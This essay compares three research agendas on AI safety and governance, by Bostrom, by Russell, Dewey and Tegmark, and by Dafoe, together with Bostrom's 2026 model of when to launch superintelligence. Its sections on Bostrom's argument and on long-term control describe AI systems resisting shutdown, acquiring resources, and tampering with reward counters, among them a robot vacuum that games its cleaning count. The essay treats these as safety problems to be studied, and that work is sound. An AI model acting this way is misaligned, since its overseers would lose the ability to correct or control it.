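# Research agendas for governing transformative AI: Bostrom (2014), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) and Dafoe (2018)

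## What are these three research agendas, and what problem do they address?

A research agenda is a published list of questions that its authors want other people to work on, with reasons and sometimes a ranking. Such lists are most useful in young fields, which have no textbook to show newcomers the open problems. Three agendas published between 2014 and 2018 cover what people should study to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe and beneficial before it becomes much more capable than it was at the time. The first makes up the closing chapters of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The second is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI researcher Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark. The third is *AI Governance* (2018), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe.

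The problem is partly technical and partly political. Bostrom compares humans with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. Humans could end up in the same position if machines surpass them in general intelligence. They have the advantage of building the machines, so much depends on whether they can set the starting conditions well enough. Dafoe gives more attention to the political part. Even a system that does exactly what its owners want could shift power from the public to a small elite, and rivals who hurry to build it first may skimp on safety.

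In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Miles Brundage (2015) argued that even though highly intelligent systems may be decades away, keeping them safe is hard enough to justify serious research today. He complained that newspaper critics kept missing this point when they answered Bostrom by listing the limitations of current AI.

### The three texts

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. According to Tom Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), it began as one chapter of a planned book on catastrophic risks in general. Bostrom spends most of the 260-page main text on how superintelligence could come about, why the default outcome could be a catastrophe, and how one might control such a system. He turns to what society should do and study only in the last two chapters, which take up roughly thirty pages. In chapter 14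 he considers the order in which technologies should arrive and how AI projects might cooperate. In chapter 15, which is six pages long, he gives advice on choosing what to work on. Grace (2015) summarised this advice for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 29*.

Bostrom told the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that he wrote the book to draw attention to the risk and give people a more realistic picture of humanity's future. He also wanted to break up what he called the control problem, ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers intend, into pieces small enough for academic research. Breaking up the problem probably influenced later agendas more than the two chapters that most resemble a research agenda. Russell and colleagues cite the book on containing an AI system, goals of limited scope and indirect ways of specifying goals, all topics from its middle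 chapters. Brundage found the closing chapters lucid but fairly abstract, with few concrete suggestions.

*Research Priorities* is much shorter, an article of around five thousand words in *AI Magazine* with more than eighty references. Its authors drafted it with input from people who attended a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and it became the basis of an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures. The article gives examples of the research that the letter advocates and warns that the list is not exhaustive. A signature is therefore good evidence of support for the letter's general aim, but rather weak evidence of support for any one item. The authors mainly address AI researchers, who in their view have a duty to ensure that their work has beneficial effects, though many of the questions need economists, lawyers or philosophers. The authors reject the label "anti-AI", which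 some people had applied to the agenda.

Dafoe finished a first draft of his agenda in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. It is a little over fifty pages long and consists largely of questions, sorted by topic, with references to existing work. He wrote it to orient researchers new to the subject, and more broadly for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritise extreme stakes. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible with limited resources. He warns that the text can feel like a "firehose". He declines to say what the field should do first, because he thinks a vast range of work needs doing and individuals should specialise according to their skills and interests.

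Dafoe writes in his preface that focusing on extreme risks need not imply that they are likely, or even that they matter most. In the introduction a few pages later, he makes the stronger claim that AI may be the most important global issue of the century.

Three organisations were behind the texts. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford, founded in 2005 under Bostrom's direction to study the largest questions about humanity's prospects. It closed on 16 April 2024. The Future of Life Institute, whose president was Tegmark, supports research that advances robust and beneficial AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI, Dafoe's group, was part of FHI when his agenda came out.

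Bostrom, Dewey and Dafoe, one author from each text, thus all worked at FHI. The later texts also draw on the earlier ones. Russell and colleagues cite Bostrom repeatedly, while Dafoe recommends Bostrom's book, including chapter 14, as a rich overview and thanks both Bostrom and Dewey for their help. Agreement among the three texts is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem, because they largely reflect one circle developing its ideas over four years, although Russell and Tegmark came from outside it.

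### The main terms

Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This could include enhanced human brains and networks of people and machines, though Bostrom considers AI the most plausible route. The definition concerns only ability. In the conversation with Fitch, Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of empathy, understanding what others feel and caring about it. A superintelligence would by definition have the understanding, but it would care only if its designers had managed to make it care. Bostrom points out that even humans can have one without the other, since psychopaths can read other people well and remain unmoved by their pain. Dafoe uses "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that is vastly better than humans at all important tasks.

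Most of Dafoe's questions concern a broader category, transformative AI, which he defines as advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. "Advanced" loosely means substantially more capable and more dangerous than the systems of 2018. Some funders use "transformative" more strictly. Dafoe quotes a 2016 definition in which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reserves the word for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other writers call AI transformative when it merely reorganises an industry.

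Dafoe chooses a middle sense because a strict definition would cut his field off from most research on the effects of AI, which does not deal with revolutions, while a very loose one would draw effort away from the effects that matter most. He adds that great changes are hard to recognise when they begin, and that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. But he gives no measure of how large a change must be to count as radical, so two people using this sense could agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it is transformative.

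AI safety is technical work on how to build AI systems that do what people want and do no serious harm. AI governance means the norms, policies and institutions under which people build and use AI, and also the study of them. Dafoe separates safety research, on how to build AI, from governance research, on the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. If engineers know how to test a system for dangerous behaviour, but the test takes six months and a competitor will launch in two, then devising the test was safety work, and creating conditions in which the company can run it without losing out to the competitor is governance work.

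Dafoe describes a scenario, set one year after the time of writing, in which a leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push could produce superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. These capabilities might include cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. Nobody knows which will come first, how they will interact, or how hard they will be to build safely. For Dafoe, the governance problem is how to prepare for this situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

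The two fields overlap. Dafoe devotes a section of his agenda to AI safety, and Russell and colleagues devote a good part of theirs to labour markets, liability law and autonomous weapons. Dafoe also makes the strong claim that the right institutions are plausibly close to "necessary and sufficient" for dealing with the risks. It is easier to defend the claim that they are necessary. Institutions can give safety researchers time and money, but they cannot guarantee that anyone finds a method that works. They would be sufficient only if they could also hold back systems that nobody knows how to make safe.

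### Forerunners, and the AI of the time

The worry was about half a century old by then. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was hopeful about this, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of these ideas that Luke Muehlhauser compiled as lukeprog (2012), traces the argument in Good's writing back to 1959, along with the warning that the machines must have the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 Good was proposing an association to study the implications, and he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by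 1980.

When Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on AI for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he reported that he could find no major works on the topic to cite. The chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", came out in 2008, according to Yudkowsky's own page. In it he argued that researchers could cause a catastrophe without malice. They might assemble a working system piece by piece without understanding it deeply, and believe without good grounds that it would be friendly.

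Leading AI researchers were less worried about the danger. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The subgroup on these questions also suggested explaining to outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

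Russell and colleagues present their article as a natural continuation of this effort and quote the panel's interim report at some length. In a section on control, they quote the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion but omit its scepticism about loss of control. Readers who know the panel only from the 2015 article will think it more sympathetic to the long-term part of that agenda than it was.

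In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a later talk, Bart Selman recalled that the panel had seen no need for urgent action, but noted that five years on the sentiment had changed among a good fraction of AI researchers. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception finally starting to work.

In those years, AI succeeded mostly at separate tasks. Russell and colleagues list speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and legged locomotion as "component tasks". In an interview that Grace reproduces, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the research arm of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. In December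 2026, a single general-purpose model can translate, write software and work on research mathematics. Such models are advanced AI in Dafoe's loose sense, and questions he raised about future systems now apply to products in daily use.

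## What did Bostrom's Superintelligence say should be worked on first?

Bostrom's advice on research priorities comes at the end of a long argument about why superintelligence would be dangerous. In chapter 7 he makes two claims about goals. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Brundage gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard, which would be implausible in a human but is logically possible. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same few intermediate goals. They would do better at almost any task, including counting grass, if they stayed in existence, kept their goals intact, became more intelligent and gained better technology and more resources.

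Bostrom thinks people might not get the chance to watch a system go wrong and then correct it. He treats the speed at which a system becomes more intelligent as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. At a point he calls the crossover, the system itself starts to contribute most of the effort. An intelligence explosion like the one Good described could then follow, unless the difficulty rises just as quickly. In chapter 5 he argues that a single project might get so far ahead that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were. If the goals were wrong, nobody could try again. Stating them correctly is also hard, since a machine might follow an instruction too literally. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI told to keep people safe and happy might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom therefore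 concludes that people must solve the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Much of the urgency depends on this fast takeoff, and Brundage says the book "hardly settles" whether it will happen. He cites three sceptics. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so no single improvement would raise all of it and one project could not plausibly outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them, which is a problem for Bostrom's fraction. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might stall AI's progress, which could also explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent.

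So far, the leading projects have stayed close together. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that it is unclear who is ahead in AI, and that any lead is only a few months. This fits Hanson's view better than the idea of a runaway project, though it cannot refute a claim about systems past the crossover. If takeoff is slow, developers can learn from failures, and less of the work on control has to be done first. Brundage thought Bostrom's ideas about design would be useful even then.

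### Questions with a deadline

In chapter 15, Bostrom suggests that people who care about fundamental questions in mathematics and philosophy could postpone some of them and help ensure that someone will be around to answer them. He quotes a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, proves that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. The joke reflects the view that a discovery's value lies in having the answer earlier. If a mathematician proves a theorem in 2014 that someone else would have proved in 2030, the world gains sixteen years of knowing it, and for many questions in mathematics and philosophy those years make little difference. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced humans, would answer fundamental questions better than today's thinkers.

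Questions about AI safety are different because they have a deadline. A solution to the control problem is of little use if it arrives a year after an uncontrolled superintelligence. Andrew Ng thought the danger was too remote to work on productively, but Bostrom's argument only requires that the work might take longer than the time left.

Bostrom argued that timeless questions can wait because machines would become better placed to answer them. In February 2026, the AI newsletter *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) reported that AI systems were solving proofs at the frontier of mathematics. This suggests that machines can help with such questions even before superintelligence. The more of these questions machines can answer, the less the world loses when a mathematician sets them aside to work on AI safety.

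People want more from mathematics than answers, however. If mathematicians work on a problem mainly to help people understand something, a machine's proof does not give them what they would have gained by working on it. This objection weakens Bostrom's claim that machines will do the job better, but it barely affects his claim about urgency. He could answer that understanding can wait too, since no disaster follows if people understand the prime numbers a few decades later. The advice also works better for individual mathematicians than for the whole profession, because AI models learned mathematics from what people had written and would have had less to learn from if every mathematician had followed his advice in 2014.

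### Robust and elastic projects

Many questions have a deadline, so Bostrom uses further criteria to choose among them. He prefers projects that are robustly positive, meaning that they would do good in a wide range of scenarios and use methods that people with a wide range of moral views could accept. He also wants problems to be elastic, meaning that a little extra effort makes a large difference. Encouraging people to be kinder would be good in almost any future, but he doubts that anyone knows how to get far with it. World peace also fails the elasticity criterion, since many people already work on it against formidable obstacles.

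The test of robustness is open to dispute. Suppose project A would bring a benefit of 10 in any future, while project B would bring a benefit of 50 in one scenario and a loss of 20 in another, and the two scenarios seem equally likely. Maximising expected value would mean choosing B, which has an expected value of 15, but Bostrom's test favours A. In the comments on *Superintelligence 29*, one reader suspected that this reflected ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options with unknown odds that usually leads to worse decisions. The same reader suggested a better justification, which is that if people tend to overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms, they will overrate fragile projects such as B most. If the probability of the good scenario is really 40%, B's expected value falls to 8 and A is the better choice.

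Bostrom comes fairly close to making this case, despite the reader's complaint that he did not. He introduces the test with the worry that well-intentioned projects could be counterproductive. The second justification is more convincing. People who work on superintelligence get little feedback on whether they are helping, so errors in their estimates can survive for years. But this only justifies marking fragile projects down, not ruling them out, so a fragile project with a large enough expected benefit should still be chosen.

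### Strategic analysis and capacity-building

Bostrom thinks two aims do best on these tests. One is strategic analysis, by which he means the search for crucial considerations. These are ideas that could change both what people should aim for and how they should pursue it. He thinks that for many important quantities, nobody knows whether an increase would be good or bad. Someone who misses a crucial consideration could be like a soldier who fights bravely on the wrong side.

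Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 27*, reports a possible example from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect around 10²² stars but have seen no sign of alien civilisations, so at least one step between a star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of humanity, something probably stops nearly every civilisation that gets this far. It is unlikely to be the kind of AI that Bostrom fears, because an AI that took over and colonised the universe would be as visible as its makers would have been if they had done so themselves. Someone who accepts this argument should worry less about AI and more about other dangers, especially those that come before it.

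An argument like this is hard to weigh because it depends on disputed ways of reasoning from the fact of one's own existence. Bostrom admits that there is no established method for finding crucial considerations and says only that the work requires difficult original thinking. A reader of *Superintelligence 29* asked how people can seek out ideas that contradict their firmest beliefs without having to consider crackpot theories, and Bostrom gives no rule for doing this.

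His other aim is capacity-building, or assembling people and money that can shift to whatever turns out to matter. He wants a network of donors who understand existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He thinks early donors are especially important because they can shape the field's culture before people with more selfish motives arrive. He would even give up some short-term technical progress to fill the field with people who care about safety and the truth.

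Culture matters because crucial considerations are useless if nobody acts on them. Bostrom imagines a project that has spent years and millions of dollars on a prototype that is finally showing progress when someone discovers that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. He wants the project to abandon the prototype, but fears that most projects would look for reasons to doubt the discovery. He concedes that it is hard to build an institution that would sacrifice so much because of a speculative argument.

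Technical safety work comes only after these two general aims, in a short list of more specific measures. This is a little surprising in a book mostly about the control problem. One reason may be Bostrom's warning that some work on control would also help people build more capable AI, and could do more harm than good by bringing superintelligence closer. He also recommends promoting good practices among AI researchers, such as promising to take more precautions as superintelligence approaches and endorsing his principle that it should serve the common good. He does not think words alone will make a dangerous technology safe, but he hopes that people who say such things may gradually come to mean them.

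These aims may be less robust than Bostrom believes. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, points out that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Capacity can also be used for opposing ends, because people who take the future seriously may still disagree about whether to build the technology they fear. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, commends Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for speaking openly about the risks of AI, but attacks him for insisting that pushing capabilities forward is the only option. Bostrom's confidence that more capacity is good therefore depends on how well such people choose, which is partly why he emphasizes strategic analysis and the culture of the field so heavily.

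### Which technologies should come first?

Chapter 14 is about which technologies to speed up and which to slow down, a choice that governments and funders face more often than individual researchers do. Bostrom argues that even if someone will eventually develop every feasible technology, it still matters when important technologies arrive, who develops them and what else exists by then. He notes that scientists call efforts to influence technological development futile when a policymaker wants to cut their funding, but almost never when one wants to increase it. He therefore proposes the principle of differential technological development, which is that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that increase existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies.

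Brundage found this hard to disagree with, but complained that Bostrom says little about which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how to do it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, argues that the deeper problem is that people often cannot tell whether a technology is protective. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, yet a country that has one might be more willing to strike first. Geoengineering could limit climate change, but it could also disrupt the Indian monsoon. Nielsen has often heard well-informed people call the answer in such cases obvious and then give opposite answers. He finds existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, easier to judge. The principle is least reliable for the long-run effects of new technologies, which is where Bostrom most wants to use it.

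According to Nielsen, Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper that also argued for developing superintelligence early, because it would help with other dangers such as destructive nanotechnology. He repeats part of this argument in 2014. If superintelligence comes first, it can reduce the risks of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. A civilisation that develops nanotechnology first therefore has to survive the risks of both. So there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it is the riskiest technology of all.

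In 2014, however, Bostrom adds strong reasons for delay. Researchers had only recently recognised the control problem, and had found most of the best ideas for solving it within the previous decade or so. Several more decades could bring great progress, and would also give people time to get better at cooperating and at thinking about global risks. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, such as an asteroid impact, which grow with the time spent in a vulnerable situation, from step risks, which come with a transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, and may shrink with preparation. He thinks the state risks from nature are small over the relevant period, so waiting seems to do fairly little harm.

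For similar reasons, he considers faster progress in computer hardware probably bad. As Grace summarises his argument, faster progress would bring AI sooner, let people build it by brute force with less understanding, and give small and less careful projects a better chance. He doesn't draw the same conclusion about brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software. It might make the first transition safer, but a second and possibly dangerous transition to AI could follow.

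These conclusions hold from what Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, which counts everyone equally, including people who will exist only if things go well. On this view, a delay of a few decades matters little if it makes a very long future more secure. The person-affecting perspective counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever one decides. Most people alive today will die within the next century unless advanced technology saves them, so Bostrom says this perspective favours speed. Grace agreed for the situation in 2015 but added that once people have a reasonable chance of living very long lives anyway, they have much more to lose from a catastrophe and should be careful about trading safety for speed.

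### The 2026 paper on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from early 2026, Bostrom turned the book's short argument for speed into a mathematical model. The paper adopts the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for later. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

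The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is x, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. This threshold is so high almost entirely because of the assumption about medicine. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

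In the next version, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400), p₀ the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which this probability declines. The expected number of remaining years with a launch at time t is then:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

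The first term counts the years people can expect to live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, P* is about 19%. At that level of risk, waiting another year would cut the risk of a failed launch by roughly two percentage points, but about the same share of people would die that year before they could benefit from a successful one. The table lists P* and the best waiting times for several rates of progress.

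| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

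The waiting times are those Bostrom reports, except that he prints 14.3 years where his formula gives 31.4. Long waits make sense only if the initial risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If research is fast, the risk soon becomes small, and if research is very slow, people would die waiting for little improvement.

Bostrom then changes some of the assumptions. If life after a successful launch is better as well as longer, it makes sense to launch earlier. If people value each additional year less than the one before, they should wait somewhat longer. He also considers people who care less about the distant future, and says that none of these changes overturns the basic result. But by his formulas, discounting future years at 3% annually reduces the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never version from 97% to about 44%. With the same discounting, it rises to about 72% if life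 after the launch is twice as good as life today. The general conclusion that a high risk can be worth taking still holds, but the precise figures are not very reliable.

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more elaborate version, which separates the time until someone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a human's, from any pause before its full deployment. He expects a burst of progress in safety at the start of the pause, because researchers will then be able to study the actual system and use it to help them. In his examples, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. The best pause then often lasts between a few months and a little over a year, though it can exceed six years if the risk is very high. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".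 The result depends heavily on the early burst of progress, and the rates are illustrative assumptions.

He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. People should then adopt a policy of launching sooner if the tests go well, instead of setting a fixed date. Even with the tests, the average risk at launch in his eight scenarios ranges from about 4% to 21%.

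This version refines the idea of questions with a deadline from chapter 15. In 2014, Bostrom's main point was that work on control had to come before superintelligence. In 2026, he thinks this work is most productive in the short period after AGI becomes possible and before people deploy it widely. In the book, he advised against work that speeds up the arrival of AGI, but in many of the 2026 scenarios such work is beneficial as long as a pause follows.

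It is much less clear whether anyone could carry out such a pause. Bostrom warns that a badly designed one could drive development into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. He prefers that the leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions, because this kind of pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says leads amount to a few months, which would be too short for the pauses of over a year that he often finds best. Longer pauses would require governments or rival developers to agree, and he considers most such arrangements riskier.

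*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* met with strong criticism. Haggstrom objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many people care about, and never mentions whether the world's population would consent to the gamble. He also thinks that restricting the paper to one perspective lets Bostrom make a case for speed and then deny that he recommends it. One critic argued in the comments on the paper that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would then probably have died out long ago. The model does rule out launches with less than a 3% chance of success, but it would support one with a 5% chance, and most people alive today would presumably be glad that their ancestors had refused such a gamble.

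Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting perspective correct on its own. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that examining the parts separately is useful. In the paper he also denies that the analysis implies any particular policy. Readers may easily miss this denial. Clark, for example, summarised the paper under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

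Bostrom's view has changed less than the contrast with the book suggests, because he already said in chapter 14 that the person-affecting perspective favours speed. He has changed which perspective he works out in detail, but the paper does not establish that speed is best when future generations also count. His own test in chapter 15 is that a robust policy should be acceptable from a wide range of moral views. A pause before deployment does fairly well on this test, since the impersonal perspective would favour at least as much caution. Hurrying towards AGI does much worse, because trying to gain a few years for people alive today could prevent all later generations from existing.

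## What did Russell, Dewey and Tegmark ask AI researchers to work on?

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote for AI researchers and put technical safety work at the centre, whereas Bostrom had ranked it below strategic analysis and capacity-building. They observed that the field had mostly developed techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose, and they wanted it to work on how to make AI beneficial.

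Their agenda has two halves. The short-term half covers the economic effects of AI, law and ethics, and the computer science of robust systems, meaning systems that reliably do what people want. The long-term half is about systems that could learn from experience as broadly as humans do and surpass them at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark think a non-negligible chance of such systems is enough to justify a modest investment. This half leaves out economics and law and applies the four technical headings from the short-term half (verification, validity, security and control) to much more capable machines.

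### Jobs, cars and weapons

The economic questions begin with forecasting which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what will happen to the wages of less skilled workers. Automation could make humanity richer overall while pushing incomes towards a power law, where a few people receive a very large share. Russell and colleagues ask about the pros and cons of possible responses, from apprenticeships and tax changes to a basic income. They also suggest studying people who have not needed to work, such as aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of present-day Qatar, to find out what makes such groups flourish. Money alone may not be enough, because unemployment is closely linked to unhappiness and isolation.

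The best-known legal example is about self-driving cars. Around 40,000 people a year were dying on American roads. If self-driving cars halved that number, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits from the families of those who still died, and get no thanks for the 20,000 lives saved, because the people saved would not know who they were. Liability rules based only on the deaths could therefore keep a life-saving product off the market.

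Russell, Dewey and Tegmark ask whether autonomy can be defined precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and whether such weapons would make countries more willing to fight. In a January 2015 draft, Russell and colleagues asked how to fit these weapons into the chain of command so that responsibility and liability would "be distributed". In the published version, they ask instead how responsibility can stay with specific human actors. Spreading it among programmers, manufacturers and officers could easily leave nobody accountable for a massacre.

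Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also list criteria for judging AI policies, including whether anyone can check compliance and whether a policy can adapt as circumstances change. They don't say how to weigh these criteria, or which of the economic and legal questions matter most.

### Building the system right and building the right system

A self-driving car illustrates the technical headings. Russell and colleagues sum up verification as "Did I build the system right?" Engineers might prove, for example, that the software brakes whenever the sensors report an obstacle. Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" A car that obeys the braking rule perfectly might brake for every plastic bag on the motorway. Security means stopping outsiders from taking over the car. Control is about whether people can still intervene once the car is on the road, which the paper phrases as "OK, I built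 the system wrong; can I fix it?"

Verification had some impressive successes by 2015. For example, the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, had checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes. Robots are harder to verify because their designers only partly understand the world they work in, whereas engineers completely understand the machines that run ordinary software. Designers can prove that a robot acts correctly given the information it has, but the proof is of little use if that information is wrong.

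Learning makes verification harder still. Statistical learning theory does offer guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a system's error rate will be at most ε. In the simplest case, a learner that makes no mistakes on its training examples earns this guarantee once the number of examples, m, is large enough:

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here N is the number of rules that the system could have learned. A neural network with a million 16-bit parameters, which is tiny by current standards, could represent up to 2 to the power of 16 million rules. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a thousand would then take about 11 billion examples. The guarantee also assumes that the situations in which the system is used come from the same distribution as its training examples. Russell and colleagues call such settings somewhat unrealistic and say that the required sample sizes are prohibitive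 even in those settings.

If engineers overcome all this, their proof will show that the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ whenever the environment satisfies assumptions φ. The proof can fail to help because φ is false. For example, engineers might prove that a robot vacuum cleaner never falls down the stairs, assuming that its sensors detect every edge. If bright sunlight blinds a sensor, the robot may fall even though the proof contains no mistake.

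The proof also doesn't help if ψ is the wrong requirement. The 2015 paper takes an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. The robot will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up, because the same dirt counts each time. The designers should have asked for a clean floor instead. Even then, a more capable robot could keep the floor clean by locking the family out.

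A false assumption can make a requirement harmful. If designers assume that every small object on the floor is dirt and require the robot to pick them all up, the robot still meets the requirement when it swallows a wedding ring.

Russell and colleagues note that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code. Nobody can prove that a specification is right, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to compare it with. Any such definition would be another specification that needed checking, so a person eventually has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people want.

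The short-term work on security and control is more conventional. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark want software without bugs that attackers can exploit, and they expect both attackers and defenders to use AI. On control, they ask when a self-driving car should hand control to its driver, and more generally how to reserve human judgement for the decisions where it is most valuable.

### Problems with very capable systems

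One of the long-term problems that hardly arise with simple machines such as today's robot vacuum cleaners is how to verify a system that rewrites itself or builds its own successor. Suppose the system will adopt a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same rules of proof, the system has to prove that its own rules never lead to a falsehood, which would also prove that they are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The system could prove this about a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

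Russell and colleagues did not know whether there was a way around this, or whether other equally strong methods would run into similar trouble. The obstacle has mattered little in practice so far, mainly because developers approve new models based on tests rather than proofs, and tests avoid Gödel's limit by offering much weaker assurance.

Concepts learned in familiar situations also may not carry over to new ones. A system might learn what "harming a person" means from thousands of ordinary examples and then meet a case unlike any of them, such as editing a person's memories or running a copy of a human brain. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark said little work existed on how such concepts generalise. They wanted both theory and experiments, because people could use reliable concepts to define tasks and limits for very capable systems.

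They also doubted that people could write down everything they care about. Writing even the law as a literal goal was far beyond anyone's ability, and it would have worked badly, because legislators assume that humans with ordinary values will interpret the law case by case. A system could instead learn values from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning, designers specify the rewards and the system works out how to behave. If a driver slows down near schools even when the road is empty and there are no police, a system could infer that she cares about more than speed and fines.

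This inference depends on how people turn their values into actions. In the January draft, Russell and colleagues described the method as assuming that the person observed is also a reinforcement learner. In the published text, they assume that the person is "rational or nearly rational", which is more general, but humans do not always fit that description either.

Another danger of specifying a reward is that a very capable system might manipulate the reward signal itself. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and cleans it up again still performs the action its designers chose to count. A more capable robot could tamper with the counter that records its cleaning and not clean at all. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

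On control, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark returned to the intermediate goals that Bostrom described, which give a system reason to avoid being switched off or repurposed. They thought it might be possible to design goals or decision procedures that make a system corrigible, meaning that it does not resist such changes. They also wanted to know when a system would gain from acquiring resources such as information and freedom of action, and how to weaken that incentive. One idea was to make systems give much less weight to later rewards. If a system halves the value of a reward for every day of delay, a reward in 30 days is worth about a billionth of the same reward today, so the system would have little reason to spend a month gathering resources first. But it would also neglect any task that takes a month.

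If the problems of validity and control remain unsolved, the authors suggest studying how to confine AI systems to restricted environments.

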